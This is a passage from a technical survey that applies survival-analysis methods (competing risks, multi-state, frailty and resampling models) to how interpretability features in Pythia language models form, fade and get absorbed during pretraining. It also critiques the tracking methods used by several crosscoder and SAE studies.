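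A common mistake is to treat absorbed features as censored and calculate an ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve for loss, which gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Treating lost features as censored in the same way gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 for absorption. The two estimates add up to 87%, but only 75% of lineages have ended.

The same error can be large in medicine. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, estimated the share of patients hospitalized with heart failure who died of cardiovascular causes within five years. Censoring deaths from other causes gave 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026) explain in *The Loss or the Architecture?* that an estimate that censors other causes describes a world in which those causes do not exist.

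When a feature can disappear from the record either because the model loses it or because the dictionary fails, we want to know how often the model would lose features if the dictionary never failed. Estimating this requires an assumption about the features we stopped seeing.

### Explaining losses and forecasting them

Suppose narrow features have the same loss hazard as the features above, 0.2 per interval, but twice the absorption hazard, 0.6. Of 100 narrow features, the model loses 20 in the first interval and other latents absorb 60. The model loses 4 of the remaining 20 in the second interval. The cumulative incidence of loss is therefore 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the original group. It is lower only because more of the narrow features are absorbed before they can be lost.

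To forecast how many lineages will end in loss, we need the cumulative incidence. The cause-specific hazards are a better guide to whether narrowness makes the model drop features, and they show no difference. A group can even have a higher cause-specific hazard but a lower cumulative incidence, as *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* points out. If narrow features had a loss hazard of 0.22 instead of 0.2, they would have the higher hazard, but their cumulative incidence of loss would be 0.26, still below the other group's 0.30.

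The Fine–Gray model is a regression model for cumulative incidence. It uses the subdistribution hazard, which keeps features that have ended in another way in the group at risk. In the original example, the second interval then has 80 features at risk of loss, made up of 50 that are still present and 30 that other latents have already absorbed. The subdistribution hazard is 10/80 = 0.125, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 gives the correct cumulative incidence of 0.30. For a feature with characteristic x, the model is

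λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) exp(βx)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline subdistribution hazard. The model connects x directly to the probability of loss, but β is easy to misread. In the example, the subdistribution hazard fell from 0.2 to 0.125 even though the remaining features were just as likely to be lost as before.

*For causal analysis of competing risks*, from Statistical Horizons, simulated 10,000 cases with two competing events, A and B, and a variable that affected only B. The cause-specific model estimated the variable's effect on A as −0.009, close to the true value of zero. Because cases that had B could no longer have A, the Fine–Gray model gave a misleading estimate of −0.214, with strong statistical significance.

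The choice of model matters more when the competing event is common. Wang and Du (2026), in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, simulated heart trials and found that the two models gave nearly identical results when about 1% of patients a year died of other causes. The results differed substantially when such deaths were common and the treatment affected the two events in opposite ways. If absorption is nearly as common as in our example, the choice will matter for features too.

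Cause-specific hazards don't fully answer causal questions either. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) show in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that differences in hazards are not, in general, causal effects. Suppose a high learning rate destroys most fragile features early in training. The remaining features will be sturdier than those in a run with a low learning rate, so the later hazard could be lower even if the high learning rate doesn't protect any features.

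Comparing cumulative incidences avoids this problem. If researchers randomly assign learning rates to training runs and track every feature to the end, the difference in the share of features lost estimates the learning rate's total effect. Part of that effect may come through absorption. Separating out that part requires stronger assumptions, because researchers must estimate what would happen if absorption were impossible.

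A multinomial regression is probably the simplest choice for forecasts from checkpoint data. It gives each feature a probability of staying, being lost or being absorbed in each interval, and the three always add up to 1. With separate Fine–Gray models, however, the estimated cumulative incidences can sum to more than 1, as *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023) notes.

### Why the data cannot show that endings are independent

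The figure of 0.36 assumes that, if absorption had been impossible, the 45 absorbed features would have been lost at the same rate as the features that remained. The 30 absorbed in the first interval would then have faced a loss hazard of 0.2 in the second, and the model would have lost 6 of them. The figure would be 0.30 if none of the 45 would have been lost, and 0.75 if all of them would have been.

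All three cases produce identical records. The 0.36 figure also assumes that absorbed features stay at risk until the end of the interval. If losses and absorptions instead happen independently and at steady rates throughout each interval, the figure is 0.43. Without either assumption, the data show only that the answer lies between 0.30 and 0.75. Bedford and Meilijson discuss bounds of this kind for machines that can fail in two ways in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*.

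*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that for any pattern of observed endings, some model with independent causes fits perfectly. A good fit from such a model is therefore not evidence that the causes are independent.

Tsiatis also gave an example in which the mistake is large. Two causes of death have potential survival times that depend on each other, with joint survival function

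exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

If only the first cause existed, the probability of surviving to time 10 would be exp(−1), or 0.37. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−2), or 0.14, even with unlimited data.

Dependence between the two endings seems likely, because a feature that the model barely uses may be easy both to lose and to absorb. When the Statistical Horizons simulation added an unobserved risk factor common to both events, the cause-specific model also found an effect that did not exist, although the Fine–Gray estimate was further off. With such dependence, the cause-specific hazards still correctly describe what happens to the features that remain, but they no longer show what would happen if the other ending could not occur.

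Measuring more characteristics of each feature can help. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, Heckman and Honoré (1989) found conditions under which such characteristics make the separate survival times identifiable, but their result assumes a particular form for how the characteristics affect survival.

Researchers can keep probing for an absorbed concept at later checkpoints, whereas medical researchers can't follow a dead patient to see when a second disease would have killed them. If the model later lost absorbed concepts at about the same rate as others, it would be more reasonable to treat the two groups alike. This still wouldn't show what would have happened without absorption, since absorption itself could protect a concept.

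### Features that come back

Some features seem to disappear and then return. Stecher and colleagues match latents only between neighboring checkpoints, so a feature that goes missing at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as one death and one birth. This shortens the feature's apparent lifetime and inflates the counts of births and deaths.

A multi-state model handles returns by letting features move between states. For learned features, the natural states are absent, present, dormant and lost. "Absent" means that the feature has not formed yet. "Dormant" could mean that its latent is inactive but a new probe can still read the concept, and "lost" that the probe fails too. Each possible move has its own transition hazard:

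q_ab(t) = lim P(in state b at t + Δt | in state a at t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero

Competing risks are the special case of a multi-state model in which every feature starts in the same state and each ending is final (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, *Competing risks as a multi-state model*). Wiegrebe and colleagues give an example that allows returns, in which kidney patients can move from dialysis to a transplant and back.

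Suppose the probabilities of moving between states from one checkpoint to the next are:

| State now | Present next | Dormant next | Lost next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dormant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Of 100 features present at the start, we expect 70 to be present, 20 dormant and 10 lost at the next checkpoint. At the one after that, we expect 70 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 55 to be present, 24 dormant and 21 lost, so 79 are still either present or dormant. Counting dormancy as death and ignoring returns would give a survival of only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The general Aalen–Johansen estimator multiplies tables like this one, with a separate table for each interval.

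The transition from absent to present has the hardest hazard to estimate, because the estimate requires knowing how many features could form but have not yet formed, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed set of concepts in advance and probing for each one. They can also use the latents of a crosscoder, but that restricts the analysis to features the crosscoder learned.

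The simplest multi-state models also assume that only the current state matters. This is doubtful for features, since one that went dormant 1,000 steps ago may be more likely to return than one that has been dormant for 100,000. Repeated episodes may also be related, as Wiegrebe and colleagues note they are for pneumonia in young children. A model can allow for both by letting the hazard of return depend on the time spent dormant and the number of earlier episodes. R's survival package supports multi-state models. But no model can detect that a feature went dormant and returned between two checkpoints, because the feature appears to have been present throughout.

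### Features that end together

The collapse in the last layer of Pythia-160M removed 573 latents by one count and about 389 by another in the same paper. A single change in the layer probably caused these losses, so treating them as hundreds of independent deaths would greatly overstate the evidence.

Features in the same model may end together because those in one layer share its activations and are all measured with one SAE. They also compete for limited capacity, which can have the opposite effect. In a top-k SAE, for example, when one latent stops firing on a token, another may take its place. This competition makes losses more evenly spread than they would be if features ended independently.

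To see how much shared changes matter, suppose a study follows n features and the model loses a share p of them. If the losses of any two features have correlation ρ, the variance of the share is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 features, p = 0.4 and no correlation, the standard error is 0.015. With a correlation of only 0.05, it is 0.11, the same as for about 20 independent features. Following 10,000 features would still give a standard error of 0.11.

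Rare mass endings are worse, because a single run may show no sign of them. Suppose a layer has 600 features. In one training run out of ten, a collapse ends 95% of them, and in the other nine runs, 10% end. The average across runs is 18.5%. A researcher who studied only one run would report either 10% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points or 95% with a standard error of 0.9. Both estimates are far from the average despite their small standard errors.

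Stecher and colleagues put 95% confidence bands around their survival curves using Greenwood's formula, the variance formula that Kaplan and Meier gave. Some of their comparisons between groups have p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. Both calculations assume that lineages are independent, so the bands are probably far too narrow and the p-values far too small, although the largest differences between groups may well be real.

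### What frailty, clustering and resampling can repair

A frailty model gives each group of features a random multiplier:

h(t | x, g) = Z_g h₀(t) exp(βx)

If Z_g is 1.5 for a layer, every feature in that layer has a 50% higher hazard than an otherwise similar feature in an average layer. The model estimates how much Z_g varies between groups and accounts for this variation when calculating the uncertainty about β.

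A separate multiplier for each layer in each interval would fit the collapse in Pythia-160M better than one multiplier per layer. The last layer had 578 active latents at step 40,000 and 612 at step 80,000, so its losses were concentrated in the following interval. But Stecher and colleagues studied only four layers per model, and one collapse among four layers is little evidence of how often collapses happen.

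Clustered standard errors keep the original estimates and change only their uncertainty. The calculation adds up the features' deviations from the model within each cluster before combining clusters, so it doesn't assume that features in the same cluster are independent. This works well with dozens of clusters but poorly with four. It also assumes that the clusters are independent, which is doubtful for layers, since each layer's output feeds into the next.

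Neither method prevents a collapse from distorting a comparison between groups. If the last layer has more narrow features than the others, its collapse will make narrow features look fragile. Giving each layer its own baseline hazard fixes this by comparing features only with others in the same layer. If the collapse was a dictionary failure, researchers should also treat those features as censored and report results with and without that layer.

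Resampling whole runs is the most direct way to handle dependence between features. The researcher trains the model several times with different random starting weights, draws complete runs at random with replacement, and recalculates the survival curve for each resampled set of runs. Drawing complete runs preserves the dependence between features in the same run.

With only a few runs, comparing their results directly is simpler. Suppose five runs, each with 1,000 features, lose 38%, 45%, 31%, 52% and 34% of them. The mean is 40%, and a 95% confidence interval based on the variation between runs is about ±11 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 features as independent would give ±1.4 percentage points.

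Pythia's 16 main models are not such repeats, because they differ in size or training data. Retraining only the SAE on the checkpoints of one run takes much less compute, but it measures how much the dictionary varies, not how much the features' lifetimes would vary between training runs of the model.

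## Observations of when features form and fade during pretraining

Several research groups have tracked features through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They did not fit survival models, but their results can still serve as event data. The quality of that data depends on how each group decided whether a feature was present and whether it was the same feature as before.

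### One dictionary for all checkpoints

SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints number their latents independently, so latent 512 in one has nothing to do with latent 512 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of latents for all checkpoints at once. Ge and colleagues ran the same text through every checkpoint and combined the activations into a single list of latent values:

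f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here a^θ(x) is the list of activations at checkpoint θ for token x, and σ sets weak values to zero. All checkpoints share the values in f(x), but each has its own decoder, so a latent has one direction per checkpoint. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) ‖W_dec,i^θ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of each latent's contribution at each checkpoint. Ω sets the shape of the penalty, and λ sets its strength.

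The penalty is the main reason a latent's decoder norm (the length of its decoder vector) indicates whether the feature is present. Suppose a France latent has a value of 1 on "Paris", and the model at step 143,000 represents France with a vector of length 2. Leaving the latent out there would leave a squared error of 4, so training keeps a long decoder vector for that checkpoint. At step 0, the model has no vector for France. Any nonzero decoder vector would add something that isn't in the activations, increasing both the squared error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

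Weak features are harder to classify. In the simplest case, Ω(u) = u and the latent's direction doesn't overlap with any other. If the model's arrow has length v, the best decoder norm s minimizes (v − s)² + λs, which gives s = v − λ/2. With λ = 1, the France latent would have a norm of 1.5 at step 143,000. But any arrow shorter than 0.5 would get a norm of zero, even though the model represents the feature. This is one way a crosscoder can make a feature falsely appear specific to certain checkpoints.

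Ge and colleagues used a more complicated penalty and a rule that prevented a latent from firing at any checkpoint where its norm was exactly zero. Absent features therefore keep a small positive norm, which is why they needed the threshold of 0.3.

A fixed threshold doesn't treat all latents equally, though. *Learning to Read Out*, which uses a similar crosscoder, points out that doubling a latent's values and halving its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Only the shape of a norm's path through training is therefore meaningful, not its height. A latent whose norm peaks at 0.4 drops below 0.3 after losing a quarter of its peak, while one that peaks at 2 has to lose 85%. Dividing each latent's norms by their maximum, as *Learning to Read Out* does, removes this problem.

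### Features present at the start and features that emerge

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B and found two main groups of features. Initialization features are already present in the random network and mostly respond to specific tokens. They briefly drop and recover around step 128, then gradually decay. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different times. The proportion of each group varies with layer depth, and most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M are initialization features.

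The model's prediction error falls quickly well before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They found that its predictions came close to matching these frequencies early in training. On their account, the model needs features only after that, to improve further.

Most features change direction sharply around step 1,000. A tracking rule based on direction would record this turn as many features disappearing at once, followed by many new ones appearing. The crosscoder can treat them as the same features because each latent has a separate direction at every checkpoint. After the turn, features rotate more slowly, and their final directions still resemble the ones they had just after it.

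Different kinds of emergent features appear in a fairly consistent order. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds:

| Kind | What it responds to | Number found | When most form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a particular token | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | A token that appeared earlier in the text, when what followed it then is about to follow it again | 827 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |
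| Context-sensitive | Most tokens in a particular kind of text | 822 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |

The order of the first two makes sense because earlier research found that the circuit for repeating a sequence relies on information about previous tokens.

More complex features tend to peak later, but the correlation is weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated with the time of peak norm at r = 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Peak time also differs from onset time, since a simple feature could form early and keep strengthening until late in training.

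### What the lifetime counts mean

Ge and colleagues concluded that most emergent features persist once they form, because most were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Most of these checkpoints come early in training, so a feature present from step 1,000 to the end appears at 21 of them (66%), while one present for the last 90% of training appears at only 12 (38%).

The conclusion still holds for features that form at step 1,000 or later. Such a feature can score at most 21 and needs at least 20 to exceed 60%, so it can be missing from at most one checkpoint after it forms.

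Lower scores are ambiguous. A feature with a score of 12 might have formed at step 14,000 and lasted, or it might have formed at step 1,000 and vanished by step 34,000. A histogram of scores puts both cases in the same bar, although the first is a late onset with a censored lifetime and the second is an observed loss.

The underlying norms are sufficient for a survival analysis. For each latent, one could record the first checkpoint where its norm is above the threshold, any later drop below it, and whether the norm is still above it at step 143,000. Up to step 9,000, the timing of these events would be accurate to within 1,000 steps, but late in training it would be accurate only to within about 14,000.

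However, a latent can appear or disappear without the feature doing so. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each was present for a separate stretch of training, appearing and vanishing abruptly. The researchers then looked for similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes. After step 2,000, almost exactly one was present at any checkpoint, but the total rose from three in a dictionary of 6,144 latents to eight in one of 98,304. Counting each latent as a separate feature would give eight onsets and at least seven losses in the largest dictionary, for what is arguably one concept.

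Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and found it mainly among latents that fire often. They suggest that the model gradually refines what the feature responds to, until a large dictionary can give each version its own latent. Whether the old version "died" then depends partly on how feature death is defined.

### Features that stop mattering for a task

A feature can also remain present but lose its importance. Ge and colleagues saw this with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. Each of three latents was the largest contributor to the correct verb at a different point in training.

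In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how features form and fade in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, choosing checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests jumped or the middle layer's activations changed substantially. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

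To measure a latent's importance, they gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect next token:

m(x) = log p(wrong | x) − log p(correct | x)

The latent's indirect effect, IE, is the increase in m when its value is set to zero. A positive effect means that the latent was helping the model choose the correct token. Because removing every latent separately would be slow, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total, which they call the relative indirect effect, or RelIE:

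RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_c′ |IE_c′|

If a latent's effects at three checkpoints are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its RelIE values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Some of the results for Pythia were:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
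| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In general, detectors for particular tokens lost importance while detectors for grammatical categories gained it. New features kept becoming important even after the model's accuracy leveled off.

These results give only coarse event times. The compound-noun latent stopped mattering somewhere between steps 2,000 and 143,000, which is almost 99% of training. Bayazit and colleagues also chose checkpoints where the model changed most, so the inspection times depend on the events, which violates an assumption of standard methods for interval-censored data. They acknowledge that their conclusions could depend on this choice.

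RelIE also measures relative importance, so a falling share doesn't always mean a falling effect. If a latent's effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first checkpoint's share is 0.33. If the last effect were 0.8 instead, the first share would be only 0.10, even though the first effect was the same. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that switches from helping to hurting can have the same shares as one that helps throughout.

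Still, RelIE can capture effects that decoder norms miss. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important latents for each grammar task, removed them one at a time, and compared the damage at two checkpoints. For one task and the two earliest Pythia checkpoints, the rank correlation with the damage was 0.93 for RelIE and 0.32 for the equivalent measure based on decoder norms. The norm-based measure did much better in most other comparisons, with correlations usually above 0.75. Decoder norms seem to be a reasonable guide to importance overall, but less reliable early in training.

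The crosscoder's quality also varied between checkpoints. Replacing the layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised Pythia's prediction error by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of the difference exists because a barely trained model already predicts poorly, so replacing its activations can do less damage. But the crosscoder may also have missed more of what the final model uses. If so, some features that seem to fade by the end are still in the model, and the crosscoder fails to capture them.

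In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features that appear to be lost seem instead to be absorbed into others. A latent for English main verbs had RelIE values of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at three successive checkpoints, while a latent for relative pronouns in five languages had about a third of its total effect at each. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as single-language features merging into shared ones.

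### Starting each SAE from the last one

Xu and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint, starting each one from the weights of the previous SAE. Because the model changes only a little between nearby checkpoints, each latent should usually keep its meaning. This "warm start" also saves computation. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE used 300 million tokens, while most later ones needed only 15 million. This made it practical to use every public checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that.

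Xu and colleagues labeled 256 random latents by looking at the texts that activated them most. Some latents responded to the same token throughout training. Others began as noise and gradually acquired a meaning. The rest shifted from one meaning to another, which could involve both the loss of an old feature and the onset of a new one. But the old feature might also have moved to a different latent, so not every shift can be counted as a loss.

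To measure how gradually features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that most activated a latent at the final checkpoint. They then went back through training and measured how similar the model's activations for those tokens were at each step t:

M_i(t) = mean similarity among the 25 tokens − mean similarity among random tokens

M was usually high from the start for latents that respond to a single token, but it rose smoothly during training for latents that respond to a broader concept. The onset of a broader feature therefore depends on the threshold. If M rises linearly from 0 at step 1,000 to 0.4 at step 20,000, the onset is step 5,750 with a threshold of 0.1 and step 15,250 with a threshold of 0.3.

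Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found both gradual and abrupt onsets. The difference may come partly from how the studies measure onset. A crosscoder's penalty can hold a feature's norm near zero until the feature is strong enough to be worth including, which would make a steady rise look more sudden.

M can show when features appear but gives little information about when they disappear, because Xu and colleagues chose the tokens at the end of training. A feature that had disappeared by then would not be in the data.

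M can also fall for reasons unrelated to any particular feature. In a small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training. Random tokens then looked as similar as related ones, so M dropped to almost zero for every feature at once. An analyst who treated M as a measure of presence would record that all the features disappeared and later returned.

To test whether the warm start itself creates the appearance of gradual formation, Xu and colleagues started from the final SAE and worked backward. They found a similar overall pattern. This is good evidence for the pattern across many features, but it doesn't show that any individual feature would get the same onset date in both directions.

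### Separate SAEs with no matching

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained six independent SAEs on a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters, one at each of steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. For each SAE, they sorted all 32,768 latents by the language of the texts that activated them most. They also judged by hand whether each of the first 100 latents responded to a single token, a broader concept, or nothing recognizable. They did not try to follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next.

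At first, most latents fired on apparently random tokens in both English and Japanese. By the middle of training, more were specific to one language, and many responded to a single token. Later, the proportion that responded to both languages rose again, but these latents now fired on text with a shared meaning, such as phrases that define a term.

These results are like repeated surveys of a population that sample different people each time. They show how common each kind of feature is at each checkpoint, but not how long any feature lasts. Suppose the share of English-only latents falls from 40% to 30%. The model might have lost a quarter of its English-only features and gained none, which would be a hazard of 0.25, or it might have lost all of them and formed new ones, which would be a hazard of 1.

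The "mixed" category contains mostly noise early in training and mostly shared meanings at the end, so a steady share of mixed latents could hide a complete change in what the category contains. The judgments about concepts also come from only 100 latents per checkpoint, so a share of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### Features of the unembedding

The unembedding, or readout, matrix turns a language model's final activations into a score for every possible next token, and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* trains a crosscoder on these rows instead of on activations. Each latent stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and it keeps the same index across 32 checkpoints. The method needs only the saved weights, not any text.

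The study found that Pythia's readout changes most between steps 512 and about 1,600, when several kinds of change coincide, including rotation and the growth or decay of norms. Of the 21 dictionaries fitted to three Pythia models, 20 gave this same window and the other gave an adjacent one.

The lifetimes were much less stable. The researchers classified a latent as persistent if its norm stayed fairly high throughout training, early-decaying if it started high and then fell, and late-emerging if it did the reverse. For Pythia-160M, with 8,192 latents, the shares depended heavily on the weight of the sparsity penalty:

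| Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | Under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

Every row used the same model and checkpoints. Refitting the dictionary with a different random seed changed the shares by only about one percentage point, so an analyst who varied only the seed would badly underestimate the uncertainty.

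The share of early-decaying latents also depended on the choice of checkpoints. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. The share was still 25.4% when they kept the original dictionary and ignored everything before step 256, so the drop did not occur simply because the early part of each latent's path was missing. The early checkpoints had changed which latents the dictionary learned, and a statistical correction for delayed entry cannot recover latents that the dictionary never learned.

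*Learning to Read Out* also reports a rare experiment on what controls the timing of features. Small models started from the same weights and saw the same data but had different learning rates for the readout. Each fourfold increase in that rate made the median feature peak earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, had no visible effect. The size of the effect of the readout rate is uncertain because each setting had only one run and each shift was a single checkpoint. The direction was the same in every dictionary.

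Because the readout starts slowly, a model's behavior can also lag behind its internal features. By step 512, a probe on the final activations of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a simple sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Dating this feature's onset from the model's outputs would therefore put it too late.

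### How the identity rule biases lifetimes

These studies broadly agree that detectors for single tokens form before more abstract features, and those on Pythia find major changes near step 1,000. Researchers can observe these patterns without tracking individual features, but to measure a feature's lifetime, they must decide whether a latent at one checkpoint is the same feature as a latent at the next. Each way of deciding this leads to different errors.

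A shared index, as in a crosscoder, can make lifetimes too long or too short. They can be too long because whether a latent fires depends on all checkpoints. If the France latent fires mostly on "Paris", and the random network's activations for "Paris" already differ from those for other tokens, the latent may have a sizable norm at step 0, long before the model learns anything about France. Lifetimes can be too short when the penalty removes a weak feature or the dictionary splits one concept into several latents. The effect of dictionary size is also hard to predict. Larger dictionaries split the repeated-text feature into more short-lived latents, but in *Learning to Read Out*, tripling the size of Pythia-1B's dictionary raised the persistent share from 22% to 64%.

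A warm start probably makes measured lifetimes too long. Each latent begins with its previous weights, so its index survives by default, even if its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues describe a latent that at first responded to every use of the word "firm" but ended up responding only to the sense of "company", a change that counting by index would miss. Short training at each checkpoint could also delay the point at which a feature is recorded as gone, because a latent may need more text than it gets to move away from a feature that the model has dropped.

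Training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterward tends to make lifetimes too short. SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different latents, even on the same model, so a feature can go unmatched while the model still has it. If a permanent feature has a 5% chance of going unmatched at each interval, 74% of permanent features would seem to survive six intervals, but only 20% would seem to survive 31. Adding checkpoints to catch short-lived features therefore also creates more false losses. A looser matching rule would reduce these losses, but it would also match more unrelated features and count them as one long-lived feature. The survival curves that Stecher and colleagues fitted depend on this kind of matching.

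None of these studies applied both a warm start and later matching to the same checkpoints. Because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions, using both would give a rough range for the true survival curve. A wide gap between the resulting curves would mean that the measured lifetimes depended more on the tracking method than on the model.

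## Survival curves fitted to feature lifetimes in two Pythia models

Stecher and colleagues matched latents from separately trained SAEs into lineages and estimated Kaplan–Meier curves for them, which nobody else seems to have done for a language model's features. They found that broad features, which respond to many inputs, far outlast narrow ones. They also concluded that about 50 broad, early-forming features hold the rest of the model's features together. Broad features probably do outlast narrow ones, though the method may exaggerate the difference, and the conclusion about the 50 features is much less secure.

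### How the study tracked features

The study covers four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. Each combination of model, layer and checkpoint had its own top-k SAE, 56 in all. In Pythia-160M, each SAE had 49,152 latents, of which at most 32 could fire on any token.

Stecher and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between neighboring checkpoints, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation between activations. They counted a pair as the same feature only if its correlation was at least 0.5.

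Suppose a France latent fires on 2,000 positions at one checkpoint and on only some of these at the next. If the latent is either on or off at each position, the correlation between the two checkpoints is roughly the square root of the share of positions that remain. It therefore drops below 0.5 when the latent fires on fewer than 500 positions, and the study would record a death even though the latent had only become more specific.

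Stecher and colleagues also arranged the latents in a hierarchy. A broad latent "contains" a narrower one if it fires on a large enough share of the positions where the narrower one fires. Latents with at least ten others below them are roots, those with one to nine are mids, and those with none are leaves. One root in layer 8 of Pythia-160M responds to sentence openers such as "Although", "Despite" and "However", and has 243 latents below it.

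The study sorts changes between checkpoints into five types of event:

| Event | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Assembly (birth) | An active latent has no match at the previous checkpoint |
| Decay (death) | An active latent has no match at the next checkpoint |
| Task-general | A matched latent gains descendants and ends as a root |
| Abstraction | A matched latent gains descendants and ends as a mid |
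| Differentiation | A matched latent loses descendants and ends as a leaf |

Most of these types come from Stecher's earlier framework in *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks*, which draws on cognitive science. There, abstraction means forming a general representation, such as "vertebrate", from what "dog" and "cat" have in common. Counting descendants measures this only loosely, because a latent can gain descendants when narrower latents form elsewhere, even if the latent itself doesn't change.

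### Broad features outlast narrow ones

In both models, roots and mids lasted about equally long, and far longer than leaves. Stecher and colleagues also divided the latents born at step 1,000 into quarters by firing entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity is spread, and counted how many in each quarter survived to step 143,000.

| Result | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
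| Log-rank p-value, roots vs. leaves | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Log-rank p-value, mids vs. leaves | Below 10⁻¹⁵ | Below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Log-rank p-value, roots vs. mids | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Survival to the end, broadest quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Survival to the end, narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Although these p-values ignore dependence between latents, the difference in survival is large and appears in both models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

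The survival figures also give a rough hazard ratio. If narrow latents always have r times the hazard of broad ones, their survival is the broad latents' survival raised to the power r. This gives r = ln(0.006)/ln(0.43), or about 6.1, for Pythia-160M and about 5.7 for Pythia-410M. A roughly sixfold difference in hazard can therefore produce a 70-fold difference in final survival.

Pythia-160M had 751 roots at step 1,000, and 187 of them were in layer 11. That layer had only 37 active latents of any kind at step 143,000, so at least 150 of the roots, or 20% of the total, must have disappeared. Stecher and colleagues' claim that a latent born as a root or mid will almost certainly last to the end is therefore too strong for this model.

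More seriously, the study's criteria make it easier for narrow latents to count as lost. At the end of training in Pythia-410M, the median root fired on 4.8% of positions and the median leaf on 0.9%. To fall below the 0.5% activity threshold, the root would have to lose about 90% of its activity, but the leaf only 44%.

Matching errors could also affect narrow latents more than broad ones. If narrow features really lasted as long as broad ones, matching errors would have to remove 57% of the remaining narrow features at each of the five checkpoints after step 1,000 to turn 43% survival into 0.6%. This seems too high for matching errors alone, so narrow features probably do disappear faster. But a 30% error rate would be enough to inflate the hazard ratio from about four to six. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and counting the narrow latents that fail to match would show how common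 these errors are.

### The activity threshold excludes rare concepts

To count as active, a latent must fire on at least 0.5% of positions, or one token in 200, and few concepts are that common. If one token in 10,000 involved deception, a perfect deception latent would fire on about two of the study's 20,000 positions, well short of the 100 required. The survival curves therefore provide almost no information about most concepts that matter for safety.

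The threshold is also high for these SAEs. At most 32 of the 49,152 latents are active on each token, so the average latent fires on at most 0.065% of positions, about an eighth of the threshold. In Pythia-160M, no layer had more than 1,074 latents (about 2% of the dictionary) counted as active at any checkpoint, and the rest could be dead or fire only rarely.

Passing the threshold does not show that the model has learned anything. The four layers of Pythia-160M had 3,327 active latents in the randomly initialized network at step 0 and 2,408 at the end of training.

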